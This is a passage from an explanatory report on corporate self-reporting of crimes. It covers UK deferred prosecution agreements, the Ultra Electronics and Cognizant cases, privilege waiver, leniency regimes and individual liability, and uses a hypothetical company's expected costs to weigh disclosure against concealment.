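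The parties then go to the Crown Court twice. During negotiations, a judge decides in private whether a DPA is likely to be in the interests of justice and whether its proposed terms are fair, reasonable and proportionate. Once the parties agree on terms, the judge applies the same standards again. The DPA takes effect only if the judge approves it in open court and gives reasons. Prosecutors must then publish the agreement and the judge's reasons from both stages, although the court can postpone publication to protect another trial.

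British judges therefore have much more power over a DPA than American judges have had since *Fokker*. But they work from a statement of facts that the prosecutors and the company have agreed on, and don't hold a trial or settle disputes about what happened.

The company doesn't have to formally admit guilt. But if it breaks the agreement and prosecutors revive the charge, the statement of facts counts as an admission. Prosecutors can also bring a new case after the DPA has expired if they discover that, during the negotiations, the company gave them information it knew, or should have known, was incomplete.

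If the negotiations fail, the company has very little protection. Prosecutors generally can't use drafts of the agreement, or other material the company created solely for the negotiations, as evidence against it. They can use its emails, contracts and payment records, any investigation report it handed over before negotiations began, and anything they found by following up on what it told them. If Harrow reported its bribe to the SFO and didn't get a DPA, prosecutors could use the auditor's note about the missing consultant as evidence.

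### The SFO's promise to companies that report

The Code says that a company has no right to an invitation to negotiate a DPA, and for years companies had no written assurance of receiving one. In April 2025, the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO Corporate Guidance* (2025) said that the SFO will invite a company that reports promptly and cooperates fully to negotiate a DPA "unless exceptional circumstances apply." Nick Ephgrave, then the SFO's Director, called this "as good as a cast iron guarantee," according to Mondaq's *Shifting the dial*.

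Ephgrave's description overstates what the guidance offers. The guidance doesn't define exceptional circumstances, and the SFO decides only after the report whether the company was prompt and fully cooperative. Even if the company meets those conditions, the SFO promises only an invitation to negotiate. The negotiations may fail, and a judge may reject the agreement.

The guidance also gave companies a timetable. The SFO would:

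- contact a company within 48 business hours of its report
- decide within six months whether to open an investigation
- aim to finish DPA negotiations within six months of inviting the company to begin them.

The investigation takes place between the second and third steps and is usually the longest part. The SFO set no deadline for it, and said only that it would try to finish in a "reasonably prompt" time.

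A company doesn't have to investigate fully before it reports. If it has direct evidence of an offense, it should report soon after learning of it, and if the evidence is less clear, it can look further first. But under the Code, reporting wrongdoing without verifying it is a reason to prosecute, which makes this guidance harder to apply. After its auditor's first finding, Harrow could reasonably trace the money before calling the SFO, but it couldn't wait long once it learned where the money went.

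**Legal privilege.** The SFO says it won't penalize a company for withholding validly privileged documents, such as its lawyers' advice. But it calls waiving privilege "a significant co-operative act" and says that handing over privileged records of interviews will weigh strongly in the company's favor. A company that wants the largest discount is therefore under some pressure to hand over its lawyers' interview notes.

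**Reports to other agencies.** A report to another agency, in Britain or abroad, counts as a report to the SFO only if the company tells the SFO at the same time or immediately afterwards. The guidance gives the example of a bank or other financial firm that notifies its regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, as the regulator's rules require. That notice alone earns no credit with the SFO, but a simultaneous report to the SFO still counts even though the firm had to notify its regulator. The SFO also considers it uncooperative to report unreasonably to another country for strategic reasons. If Harrow operated in both Britain and the United States, it would do better to contact both countries' authorities on the same day than to seek an American declination first and approach the SFO later.

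The SFO can still invite a company that stayed silent to negotiate a DPA if the company provides "exemplary" cooperation once caught. A knowing failure to report counts against the company, but the Mondaq article suggested there might still be a case for waiting to see whether the SFO found out.

### The October 2026 changes

Ephgrave's successor, Graham McNulty, said in June 2026 that he wanted more companies to report themselves, "which will lead to more DPAs." On October 13, the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) revised its *SFO Cooperation Guidance*. Under the revised guidance, lawyers for a company that is still deciding whether to report can meet the SFO's Director of Legal Services without naming their client, for example to ask whether the SFO is the right agency to approach.

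This helps a company that doesn't know where to report, but the company still won't know what will happen if it does. WilmerHale's *UK SFO Offers Companies Early Dialogue but the Self-Reporting Dilemma Remains* (2026) points out that a company that gives a vague, hypothetical account will get only hypothetical reassurance, while a detailed account may identify the company. The SFO keeps a note of the meeting and shares it with its Intelligence Division, and the guidance doesn't explain how the SFO will treat what it learns. Only a few firms sell large pumps to foreign governments, so Harrow's lawyers couldn't say much before the SFO worked out who their client was.

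The other changes are smaller. The six-month period for DPA negotiations now starts when the company accepts the invitation, and applies "wherever possible." Cooperation now includes making former employees and agents available for interview where the company can. It also includes considering the main areas of risk across the business and, where appropriate, taking proportionate steps to make sure that the company has reported all of its offenses. The SFO had just spent several years dealing with a company that had failed to report some of its offenses.

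### From a third off the fine to a half

Schedule 17 requires any penalty in a DPA to be "broadly comparable" to the fine a court would have imposed after a guilty plea. A defendant who pleads guilty at the earliest opportunity normally gets a one-third reduction, so one third was the obvious discount for a DPA.

Judges soon allowed larger discounts. In the Sarclad case in July 2016, Sir Brian Leveson said that 50% could be appropriate because the company had made its admissions long before anyone charged it, and he wanted to encourage others to do the same. In January 2017, the engine maker Rolls-Royce also received 50%, even though it hadn't reported itself before the SFO began asking questions. Leveson accepted that its cooperation had been extraordinary enough to treat it like a company that had reported itself. Self-reporting has therefore not been essential for a DPA or the largest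 discount.

In 2020, G4S Care and Justice Services, part of a security group, received a discount of only 40% on its penalty. The judge reserved 50% for exemplary cooperation and decided that the company's cooperation hadn't reached that standard until October 2019.

If a fine were £12 million before any discount, a company would pay £8 million after a guilty plea and £6 million under a DPA with a 50% discount. A court can probably accept that £6 million is broadly comparable to £8 million. The 75% discount that American prosecutors can give for a near miss would leave £3 million, which would be much harder to justify. Unless Parliament changes the statute, the SFO has little room to compete with American discounts.

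### Ultra Electronics

On May 1, 2026, a judge approved the SFO's first DPA since July 2021. The agreement is with Ultra Electronics Holdings, a British defense and aerospace supplier that had about 4,500 employees at the time of the offenses. The SFO charged the company with three counts of failing to prevent bribery, one in Oman and two in Algeria.

The judgment in *Serious Fraud Office v Ultra Electronics Holdings* (Hilliard, 2026) sets out the agreed facts. In Oman, Ultra's staff wanted a contract worth between £150 million and £200 million to supply technology for two airports. They discussed budgeting about £1.3 million for a "third man" who could secure it. A joint venture that Ultra controlled won the contract in 2011 and later paid that sum to a supposed consultant. The SFO and Ultra agreed that one could infer the staff meant some or all of the money for an official. In Algeria,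 agents stood to receive large commissions if Ultra's bids for two public contracts succeeded in 2016 and 2017, but both bids failed. The judge made no findings against any individual, and the SFO has decided not to charge any individuals.

The penalty calculation starts with harm, which in a bribery case normally means the gross profit the company made or hoped to make. Although Ultra's Omani contract ended in a reported loss of £31.8 million, the SFO based the harm figure on the intended gain, which it estimated from the profit the joint venture had expected, the agents' fees, and what Ultra made from related sales. It then multiplied this figure by 300%, the starting point for "high" culpability, because the conduct involved corrupting national officials over a sustained period.

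| Step | Oman | Algeria | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | £5,329,000 | £1,461,000 | £6,790,000 |
| Multiplied by 300% | £15,987,000 | £4,383,000 | £20,370,000 |
| After 45% off for reporting and cooperation | £8,792,850 | £2,410,650 | £11,203,500 |
| After a further 10% off for overlap between the offenses | £7,913,565 | £2,169,585 | £10,083,150 |

Ultra gave up no profits because it had none left. It also paid £4.8 million toward the SFO's costs, which brought the total to about £14.9 million.

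### Why the discount was 45% and the case took eight years

In early 2018, a business partner of one of the Algerian agents threatened to sue Ultra over unpaid fees and mentioned "dubious" payments. Algerian newspapers began reporting corruption allegations around the same time. Ultra began an internal investigation and reported to the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) in March. The SFO's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2026) with Ultra describes the disclosure as prompt. American prosecutors might have disagreed. They denied Extreme Networks a declination because it reported just before a journalist's article appeared.

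The SFO invited Ultra to negotiate in February 2021. In July 2022, when the negotiations were nearly complete, Ultra first told the SFO about Oman. It said it had investigated the matter in 2015 and found no evidence of bribery. The SFO interpreted the documents differently and withdrew from the negotiations that November. It had concluded that the conditions for a meaningful agreement weren't in place, according to its *SFO secures £10m from British defence supplier*. Under the Code, prosecutors shouldn't begin negotiations until they have identified the full extent of the alleged offending, and Oman turned out to account for most of it.

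The private equity firm Advent had bought Ultra in August 2022, a few weeks after the disclosure, and replaced its management. New outside lawyers investigated the company's business in Oman, China and elsewhere, and presented their findings to the SFO between early 2024 and early 2025. Meanwhile, the SFO extended its own investigation to every country where Ultra had operated, interviewed witnesses abroad, and obtained emails and bank records from other governments. The lawyers found suspicious payments to agents in China going back to 2005, but these predated the Bribery Act and the evidence wasn't strong enough to include them.

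The case took eight years partly because the SFO had to investigate Ultra twice. But nearly three years passed between Ultra's report and the first invitation, before Oman had come up. The targets in the 2025 guidance wouldn't necessarily have shortened that period, because they don't limit how long an investigation can take.

Hilliard gave Ultra a 45% discount for its report, its four years of valuable cooperation, and its exemplary cooperation under the new owners. Ultra missed the full 50% because of its late disclosure about Oman. The full discount would have reduced the penalty by another £916,650, to £9,166,500. The late disclosure probably also added legal fees and delay.

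Ultra's decision to disclose the conduct in Oman at all affected a larger sum. If the DPA had covered only Algeria, with a 50% discount and no reduction for overlap, the penalty would have been about £2.2 million. Including Oman raised it by nearly £8 million. Staying silent would still have been a serious risk. A DPA doesn't protect a company from prosecution over conduct it hasn't disclosed, and the SFO could have reopened the Algerian case if it learned that Ultra had withheld relevant information. But if Ultra had not investigated Oman in 2015, it would have had no file to disclose.

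Hilliard approved the DPA mainly because Ultra had become "effectively a different entity," with new owners, managers and practices. He also wanted to protect innocent employees and the British defense industry, and to encourage other companies to report. HSF Kramer thinks the case may send a mixed message about cooperation, since Ultra withheld a serious matter for four years and lost only five percentage points of its discount. That is a fair criticism of the discount, but negotiations resumed only after a takeover had removed the people who ran the company, and few boards would choose to get a DPA that way.

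### What reporting would save Harrow in Britain

Suppose Harrow does enough business in Britain for the SFO to charge it with failing to prevent its $300,000 bribe. Its $4 million profit, multiplied by 300%, gives a starting fine of $12 million. If it reports and gets a DPA with a 50% discount, it pays a $6 million penalty and gives up the $4 million profit, a total of $10 million. If it stays silent, gets caught and pleads guilty, the fine falls by a third to $8 million and it still gives up the profit, a total of $12 million. In either case it would also owe the prosecutors' costs.

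On these figures alone, reporting saves money only if the chance of getting caught exceeds 83%. For an American declination, which would cost Harrow $4 million, the chance has to exceed only 29%. If Harrow expects that, once caught, it would cooperate as well as Rolls-Royce did, it could pay the same $10 million without reporting, so reporting could never save it money.

A British company therefore reports mainly to avoid a conviction. The value of avoiding one depends on what the company sells and to whom. Under the earlier assumptions, the chance of discovery is 30% once the auditor has written a report, and Harrow should report the bribe if a conviction would cost it more than about $21 million in lost business. If Harrow hasn't investigated yet and the chance of discovery is only 10%, investigating and then reporting makes sense only if a conviction would cost it more than $88 million.

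A defense supplier might lose that much if governments stopped buying from it, but even for Ultra the threat was uncertain. The SFO noted that British public bodies don't have to exclude a supplier for failing to prevent bribery. They can choose to, and other countries have their own rules.

The threat also depends on whether the SFO can win in court. Law360's *The Top White-Collar Crime Cases In 2026* (2026) discusses the Ultra agreement alongside the collapse of the SFO's prosecution of London Mining in the same half-year. A company that doubts the SFO could convict it has less reason to report. WilmerHale makes a similar point about companies that doubt the SFO would find the offense.

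### Procedures as a complete defense

Unlike American federal law, British law makes good procedures a complete defense to the "failure to prevent" offenses. For bribery, the company must show that its procedures were "adequate." For fraud, it must show that they were "reasonable," or that it couldn't reasonably have been expected to have any. The fraud offense took effect on September 1, 2025.

According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Prosecutions*, the fraud offense applies only to organizations that meet at least two of three conditions: turnover above £36 million, a balance sheet above £18 million, and more than 250 employees. The bribery offense has no minimum size.

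A company that succeeds with this defense is not convicted or fined, so it needs no DPA. The company doesn't need to have found or reported the crime to use the defense. Prosecutors should consider the defense when they decide whether they have enough evidence to charge, so a company with strong procedures might never reach court. The Serious Fraud Office's *SFO Guidance on Evaluating a Corporate Compliance Programme* lists six reasons for the SFO to examine a company's program, including to assess this defense, to decide whether to prosecute and to decide whether to offer a DPA.

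If prosecutors instead charge the company with a senior manager's crime, good procedures are no defense, but they can still count in the company's favor when prosecutors weigh the public interest.

Companies get much less credit for a program that falls short of the standard. Ultra had anti-bribery policies, but HSF Kramer describes them as generic, out of date and easy to ignore. Ultra had no formal process for assessing bribery risks, and its procedures wrongly classed some countries as low risk, so its Algerian agents didn't get the more thorough checks. The company accepted that its procedures weren't adequate. The SFO cited the program as a reason to prosecute, because it had been ineffective, but also as a reason not to, because it existed and Ultra had since overhauled it. When the SFO calculated the penalty, it recognized Ultra's prevention efforts as a sign of lesser culpability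 but left the multiplier at 300%.

The defense can make a DPA unattractive to a company that thinks its procedures were adequate. Prosecutors can offer a DPA on a reasonable suspicion, and the company would then pay a fine, reduced by half, for an offense of which a jury might acquit it. At trial, however, it would have to persuade the jury that its procedures were adequate even though someone had got around them. If it lost, it would be convicted and get no discount for an early plea.

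Harrow would have a weak case, because it had little in place to prevent the payment besides its written ban. The government's guidance on adequate procedures includes monitoring and review, so more audits would help Harrow defend itself against a future charge, but only if it acted on the results. If the auditor found three more fake consultants and Harrow changed nothing, prosecutors could use the audit reports to show that its procedures were inadequate when it paid a fourth.

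## Civil claims and regulatory penalties that follow a disclosure

In September 2016, the IT services company Cognizant told US authorities that it might have paid bribes for building permits in India. Prosecutors later declined to charge it and required it to give up $19.4 million in gains. But a regulator and investors brought claims, and the affair cost Cognizant and its insurers about $186 million in total.

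A declination, NPA or DPA settles a company's case only with the prosecutors who grant it. Other people can still bring claims over the same conduct, and a disclosure often gives them evidence.

| Who can act | What they can seek | How a disclosure helps them |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Losses from a fall in the share price, if the company misled them | It shows what the company had left out of its reports |
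| Customers, competitors and other victims | Damages for fraud, overcharging or lost business | They learn that someone harmed them, and who |
| Regulators | Civil penalties and profits | They can start from the company's own account |
| Foreign prosecutors | Their own charges and fines | Governments share information, and many settlements are public |
| Public agencies that buy from the company | Exclusion from contracts | Admitted facts can justify exclusion without a conviction |
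| Shareholders suing on the company's behalf | Damages from its directors | Records show what the board knew |

Most of these claimants only have to show that their version of events is more likely than not, which is a lower standard than a criminal prosecutor must meet. US agencies can debar a contractor on the same standard, without a conviction. The deciding official must consider whether the company can be trusted now, so it helps if the company has reported the crime and dismissed the culprits. An agency can also debar a contractor whose managers knowingly failed to report credible evidence of certain crimes connected with its government contracts.

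Regulators often penalize a company that prosecutors have chosen not to charge, as the Treasury did with Extreme Networks. Radical Compliance's *$25M to End Cognizant FCPA Case* describes a pattern in foreign bribery cases, in which the Justice Department declines to prosecute and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, imposes a civil penalty for weak internal controls.

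An American declination doesn't stop another country from prosecuting. If Harrow's declination letter became public, the government that bought its pumps could charge the company and try to cancel the contract.

In Britain, investors can sue a listed company if its managers knew that information it published was misleading, or if they dishonestly delayed publishing information. Macfarlanes' *When should companies self-report?* suggests that some boards may fear such a claim more than a criminal investigation, because so many high-profile prosecutions have collapsed.

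### Directors who ignore warnings

Under a rule that Delaware's courts developed from the 1996 *Caremark* case, directors can be personally liable if they made no good-faith effort to set up a system for learning about serious legal risks, or if they consciously ignored the warnings it produced. Shareholders bring the claim in a derivative suit on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. Boeing's shareholders alleged both failures after the 737 MAX crashes. The case settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

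The rule gives directors a personal reason to look for misconduct, since it covers boards that never set up a system to find it. But shareholders must prove bad faith, and a board that receives regular compliance reports and asks a few questions about them is usually safe. A specific warning puts the board at greater risk. If the auditor's note about the missing consultant reached Harrow's board and the directors closed the file, shareholders could cite the note against them.

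Shareholders filed eight derivative suits over the payments at Cognizant. Shareholders normally have to ask the board to sue first, unless the directors are too compromised to decide fairly. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the federal case because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that asking the board would have been futile, according to Faegre Drinker's *Like Delaware, the Third Circuit Will Now Apply De Novo Review* (2024).

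### What Cognizant paid

Prosecutors alleged that Cognizant had authorized a construction company to pay a $2 million bribe for a permit to build a campus in Chennai. Cognizant's share price fell 13.3% when it announced its investigation on September 30, 2016 (Carrier Management, 2021). The first investors sued on October 5. They claimed that the company had concealed the bribes and overstated the strength of its compliance program, according to the law firm Willkie.

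Cognizant's disclosure and the government's case then helped the investors strengthen their complaint and seek evidence. In August 2018 a judge dismissed part of their lawsuit. In February 2019 prosecutors indicted the company's former president and its former chief legal officer, and the SEC published its findings. The investors rewrote their complaint, and BLB&G's *Second Amended Class Action Complaint* (2019) has a heading for the "new facts" in the indictment and the SEC's order. The judge allowed the new version to proceed in June 2020. The next month, at the Justice Department's request, he paused the exchange of evidence until the criminal case ended, but the investors could still seek documents that Cognizant had produced to prosecutors for that case.

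Part of the lawsuit had survived in 2018, so the investors might have won a settlement without this help. In September 2021 Cognizant agreed to pay them $95 million, without admitting that their claims were valid.

The table combines the government payments in the Stanford FCPA Clearinghouse's *Enforcement Action Dataset*, the legal costs in Business Standard's *Investigation, legal expenses towards FCPA violation costs Cognizant $63 mn*, and the settlement in Cognizant's *Form 10-Q* (2022).

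| Cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Gains paid to the Justice Department | $3.0m |
| Gains paid to the SEC | $16.4m |
| Interest paid to the SEC | $2.8m |
| SEC fine | $6.0m |
| Investigation and related lawsuits, 2016 and 2017 | $63.0m |
| Settlement with investors | $95.0m |
| Total | About $186m |

Insurers covered $75 million of the settlement, which left Cognizant with about $111 million to pay. Its real share could be lower, because insurers also reimbursed some of its legal costs, or higher, because the table omits legal bills after 2017. Those bills included the defense of former executives, which the company's bylaws and contracts required it to fund, and its insurance for this had run out by September 2021. The Justice Department dropped the charges against the two executives in April 2025, and the SEC dropped its case that July, according to Willkie (2025).

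Despite these figures, Cognizant may still have been right to disclose. If someone else had exposed the payments, investors would probably have sued anyway, and the company might have faced a criminal fine as well. But a company that discloses is certain to face these claims, which it would otherwise face only if it got caught.

That difference could change Harrow's decision. Suppose the chance of discovery is still 10% if Harrow never looks and 30% once its auditor writes a report, but civil claims and regulators' penalties now add $10 million whenever the bribe becomes public.

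| Harrow's choice | Expected cost before | With $10m in other claims |
|---|---|---|
| Never look | $1.4m | $2.4m |
| Find the bribe and conceal it | $4.2m | $7.2m |
| Find the bribe and disclose it | $4.0m | $14.0m |

Harrow previously had a slight reason to disclose a bribe it had found, but now concealing it costs about half as much as disclosing it. Juries and regulators may treat a cover-up more harshly, but the other claims after a cover-up would have to reach about $33 million before disclosure became cheaper.

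### How cooperation can waive privilege

A company can normally keep confidential its communications with its lawyers and the documents they prepare for litigation. It can lose, or "waive," this protection by showing the material to an outsider. Companies have argued for "selective waiver," under which they could show protected material to the government without having to give it to anyone else.

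A federal appeals court accepted the idea in 1978, in *Diversified Industries v. Meredith*, but most others have rejected it. In *Westinghouse v. Republic of the Philippines* (1991), Westinghouse had let the SEC and the Justice Department see its lawyers' findings on whether it had paid bribes to win a nuclear power contract. The Philippine government sued the company, and the court held that Westinghouse could no longer withhold the material. Harrow would face the same risk if the country that bought its pumps sued it. In *In re Qwest Communications* (2006), a telecommunications company had given federal investigators about 220,000 pages of protected documents under confidentiality agreements. The company still had to give them to shareholders who were suing it.

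A company can waive privilege by describing its internal investigation to prosecutors, as Cognizant did. Its lawyers gave them detailed accounts of 42 interviews with 19 employees, according to Davis Polk's *Federal court finds company broadly waived privilege by disclosing investigation findings*. The two indicted executives demanded the underlying records for their defense. In February 2022 the judge ruled that Cognizant had waived privilege, and that the waiver extended to interview memos, notes and summaries it had never handed over, as Presnell on Privileges' *Court Imposes “Significant Waiver” for Disclosure of Privileged Investigation to DOJ* (2022) explains. Cognizant then produced the summaries but blacked out the parts it hadn't shared with prosecutors. The judge rejected those redactions, according to King & Spalding's *Cognizant Technology’s Privilege Waiver*, but didn't order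 disclosure of the whole investigation, as the executives had wanted.

The ruling came after Cognizant had settled with its investors, so it didn't affect that settlement. But according to Perkins Coie, the judge reasoned that Cognizant had given the material to a potential adversary while under threat of prosecution. Private plaintiffs could use the same argument against another company.

Under the CEP, a company doesn't have to waive privilege to earn full credit. It can hand over invoices and bank records, which aren't privileged, and describe the facts without repeating what employees told its lawyers. But prosecutors also want the source of each fact, and Buchalter (2022) warns that a company most risks a waiver when it discusses sources and the contents of interviews. The committee that drafts the federal rules of evidence proposed a form of selective waiver in 2006, then dropped it.

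English law is more protective. In *British Coal v Dennis Rye* (1988), a company had given privileged documents to the police for a criminal investigation, and the Court of Appeal held that it could still withhold them from the defendants in its civil suit. In 2015 the High Court applied this principle, called limited waiver, to documents that the bank RBS had given to regulators on confidential terms. A company that gives the SFO its lawyers' interview notes should therefore state in writing that it is waiving privilege only for that purpose. An American court might still not respect the limit if investors sued the company in the United States.

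### Crediting one penalty against another

Since 2018 the Justice Department has told prosecutors to coordinate with other agencies so that a company doesn't pay more than once for the same misconduct. In Cognizant's case, prosecutors calculated its gains at $19,370,561 and subtracted the $16,394,351 it was giving up to the SEC. Without this credit, Cognizant would have paid the two agencies about $44.5 million instead of $28.1 million.

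The credit didn't remove the SEC's fine or interest, and it didn't affect the investors' claims. Coordination between agencies can't reduce a private claim, so lawmakers have used other methods to limit what companies owe after a disclosure.

### Environmental audit privileges

Colorado, where Coors had disclosed its ethanol emissions, passed an environmental audit privilege in 1994. Some states also offer immunity from penalties for violations that a company discloses and corrects.

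The Texas law of 1995 provides both an audit privilege and immunity from state penalties. The privilege applies in civil lawsuits and administrative proceedings, so a company can withhold its audit report from neighbors who sue over pollution as well as from the state. To qualify for immunity, a company must generally notify the state before it begins the audit, then promptly disclose and correct what it finds. The immunity therefore rewards companies for planning an audit, which a declination does not.

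The protection doesn't cover monitoring data that the law already requires a company to collect, and the immunity doesn't extend to damages for people harmed by the pollution. State law also can't bind the EPA, and federal courts don't have to apply a state privilege to claims under federal law. The EPA has long opposed audit privileges, preferring to reduce penalties and leave the evidence available.

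### Antitrust leniency

The Justice Department's Antitrust Division won't prosecute the first company to report a price-fixing cartel, provided it meets conditions that include prompt reporting and cooperation. On its own, this promise would leave the company exposed to lawsuits that could ruin it. Victims can sue any member for three times the losses that the whole cartel caused them, and that member can't make the others contribute.

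In 2004 Congress limited this liability for companies that receive leniency, and it made the limit permanent in 2020. Such a company owes only the actual losses on its own sales. To qualify, it must give the victims a full account of what it knows, hand over relevant documents and make witnesses available. The judge in the civil case decides whether the company has helped enough.

Suppose three companies fix prices, and each overcharges its customers by $30 million. Any one of them could owe $270 million, three times the total overcharge. If one confesses and qualifies for reduced liability, it owes $30 million. The other two are still liable for the other $240 million, so the victims can recover the full amount unless those two companies run out of money. Under British law, a company that received immunity from competition penalties must also compensate the other price-fixers' customers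 if those customers can't get full compensation elsewhere.

A bribery case rarely involves other solvent companies that could absorb the cost in this way. If a law simply cut the $10 million of other claims against Harrow by two-thirds, disclosure would cost about $7.3 million. That is almost the same as the $7.2 million expected cost of concealment, but about three times the $2.4 million expected cost of never looking. Even if the law removed those claims entirely, Harrow would still forfeit $4 million, which is more than the expected cost of never looking.

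### The False Claims Act and the health pilot

The False Claims Act lets the federal government recover three times what it lost to false bills, plus a penalty for each false claim. Private whistleblowers can also sue on the government's behalf, although defendants are arguing that those suits are unconstitutional. The government recovered a record $6.8 billion in fiscal 2025, about $5.7 billion of it from health care, according to National Law Review's *False Claims Act Roundup Series* (2026).

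Discovering a past billing mistake can expose a hospital or clinic to liability. An honest mistake doesn't violate the False Claims Act, but Clark Hill's *DOJ’s 2026 Corporate Enforcement Policy* notes that an overpayment can become a problem under the Act once there is evidence of knowledge or reckless disregard. Once a provider identifies a Medicare overpayment, such as through an audit, it generally has 60 days to return the money, with extra time for a good-faith investigation. Keeping the money longer can itself break the law.

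Since 1998, providers have been able to report possible fraud to the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services under a separate protocol. Reporting reduces what they owe but doesn't eliminate it. TVH, which treated patients in private Medicare plans, reported invalid diagnosis codes in 2024 and promptly corrected the problem, but still had to settle with the government, according to WilmerHale's *Recent DOJ Settlements Highlight False Claims Act Scrutiny of Medicare Advantage Providers* (2026). Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that a home-health company received credit for disclosing its own conduct and paid $34 million.

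In October 2026, the Justice and Health Departments launched a pilot program with a larger reward. *DOJ, HHS launch self-disclosure pilot for health FCA violations* (Appel, 2026) reports that health care companies that voluntarily disclose violations may be able to pay less than half of what they would ordinarily owe. If they would ordinarily owe triple damages, a clinic that overbilled Medicare by $2 million could pay less than $3 million instead of $6 million.

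That may be only a small improvement. Under the inspector general's protocol, settlements already tend to start at 1.5 times the government's loss, which is half of triple damages. If a clinic had to repay at least the $2 million it took, the pilot could save it up to $1 million more. That might persuade some clinics to report overbilling they already know about, but it seems unlikely to pay for many new audits.

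### The cost to victims

The obvious objection is that all these protections take money or evidence from people who did nothing wrong. Prosecutors can waive the government's own fine, but waiving a customer's claim is harder to justify. Someone who fell ill near a polluting factory may need the company's audit report to prove what caused the illness.

Supporters reply that some victims would otherwise never learn that anyone had harmed them. A cartel's customers, for example, see only high prices. If they have a 10% chance of discovering the cartel and would then recover triple damages, they can expect to recover 30% of their losses. If a company confesses because its liability is limited to actual losses, its customers can recover all of theirs. On these assumptions, customers gain from the limit whenever their chance of discovering the cartel is below one in three.

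The argument works only for confessions that wouldn't have happened without the limit. If a company would have confessed anyway, its customers lose up to two-thirds of what it would have owed them. The argument is also much weaker for audit privileges. The antitrust law requires the company to help its victims prove their case, but a privilege may keep the best evidence from them even after the company has reported the violation to the state.

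Giving up a damages multiplier is easiest under the False Claims Act, because the government is the main victim and can choose to accept less, though it can't do so on behalf of a patient who had an unnecessary operation. Cognizant's investors had no multiplier to give up because American securities law generally limits them to their actual losses. Any cut to their claims would have reduced their compensation, although some of them still owned shares and so were helping to pay for their own settlement.

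## Individual liability and whistleblower awards

If Harrow earns a declination, prosecutors can still charge the sales manager who paid the bribe and anyone at head office who helped him, because the CEP protects only the company. Prosecutors declined to charge the nonprofit USRA after it reported an employee, but a court had already sentenced that employee to 20 months in prison. Prosecutors also declined to charge Cognizant but indicted two of its former executives. Antitrust leniency, by contrast, can also cover employees who admit their part and cooperate.

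Some of the people deciding whether Harrow should report may therefore expose themselves to liability if it does. Meanwhile, an employee who did nothing wrong may be able to earn a large award by reporting to the government.

### What a company must say about its people

Harrow would have to tell prosecutors about people outside the company as well as its own staff. In its 2025 text, DOJ mentions customers, competitors and agents, and expects a company to point out evidence it doesn't hold, such as a consultant's bank records. Covington (2026) notes that companies should also make third-party agents available for interviews under the March 2026 policy. That could be difficult if Harrow's consultant lives abroad and has stopped answering its calls.

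The Fifth Amendment lets employees refuse to answer prosecutors' questions. But Harrow can give prosecutors what employees tell its lawyers, because those lawyers represent the company and not the employees. An employee who understands this may say very little, which makes it harder for the company to find out what happened.

### From the Yates memo to 2026

On September 9, 2015, Sally Yates, then Deputy Attorney General, told prosecutors in a memo to give a company no cooperation credit unless it provided all the relevant facts about the individuals involved. Her other instructions, listed in the Justice Department's *Individual Accountability*, included focusing on individuals from the start of an investigation and settling with a company only if prosecutors had a clear plan for resolving the related individual cases.

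Companies worried that they would have to finish investigating an offense before reporting it. Two months later, Yates said that a company could still earn credit if it came forward before it knew all the facts, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Clarifies Policy on Prosecutions of Executives for Fraud* (2015).

In 2018 the Department relaxed the rule and required companies to identify only people who were substantially involved. Lisa Monaco, the Deputy Attorney General under President Biden, reversed this in October 2021. *Directors Challenged to Respond to New DOJ Corporate Fraud Initiative* (Peregrine, 2021) describes the change as a return to the stricter approach of the Obama years. The difference matters to people with minor roles in a scheme, such as a Harrow clerk who doubted the consultant's invoices but paid them anyway.

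The second Trump administration has been more lenient toward companies but has kept the emphasis on individuals. Prosecuting individuals became the Criminal Division's top priority in May 2025, according to Benesch. Beveridge & Diamond's *Department of Justice Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Criminal Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure* notes that the CEP's stated purposes also include holding culpable individuals accountable.

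Prosecutors haven't always followed through. Brandon Garrett found that they had charged individuals in only about a third of the cases in which companies signed federal DPAs or NPAs between 2001 and 2014. In 2025, the Criminal Division's Fraud Section charged more than 250 individuals and brought 15 corporate enforcement actions, according to Mondaq. But many of those individuals probably had no connection to a company that reported itself, so the 2025 figures are weak evidence of what happens to employees after a disclosure.

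### Acquittals after British agreements

The SFO has a much worse record. It charged 14 people over the conduct behind five of its DPAs and convicted none of them.

| Company and year of DPA | People charged | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sarclad, 2016 | 3 | A jury acquitted them |
| Tesco, 2017 | 3 | A judge found that two had no case to answer, and the SFO then dropped its case against the third |
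| Serco, 2019 | 2 | The SFO offered no evidence, after failing to disclose documents properly |
| Güralp Systems, 2019 | 3 | A jury acquitted them |
| G4S, 2020 | 3 | The SFO offered no evidence |

In other cases the SFO charged no individuals. It closed its investigation of individuals at Rolls-Royce in 2019 and decided not to charge anyone over Ultra's payments in Oman and Algeria. The Crown Prosecution Service may have more success against individuals. In August 2025 it charged 11 people over the conduct behind its £615 million DPA with the gambling company Entain.

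Brown and Smart write that prosecutions of individuals "remain challenging." One reason is that a company can agree to a statement of facts to end the case, whereas an executive facing prison will contest every line. Prosecutors also need proof beyond reasonable doubt at trial, which they don't need for a DPA. The acquittals mean that some companies have paid large penalties for crimes that no court has found anyone guilty of, though they don't show that the companies were innocent.

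This record makes disclosure less frightening for a British executive, but they would still probably lose their job and might wait years for a trial.

### When the person deciding is at risk

Suppose Harrow's head of finance approved the payments to the consultant and ignored the auditor's note. The government has a 50% chance of discovering the bribe if Harrow says nothing. Civil claims aside, Harrow would pay $14 million if caught and $4 million if it disclosed and received a declination, so disclosure saves shareholders an expected $3 million.

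If the head of finance owns 1% of the shares, his part of that saving is $30,000. But if there is a 40% chance that prosecutors would charge him once they learned of the bribe, disclosure would double his risk of a criminal charge, from 20% to 40%. He therefore has a strong reason to tell the board that the evidence is thin, or that the lawyers should investigate for another six months.

A board can reduce this problem by giving the decision to directors who had no part in the events, advised by lawyers the executives didn't choose. Letting the auditor take the note straight to the board also helps. New owners may find disclosure easier still. At both Campus Eye and Ultra, people who had bought into the business after the alleged misconduct began had much less to fear from disclosing it.

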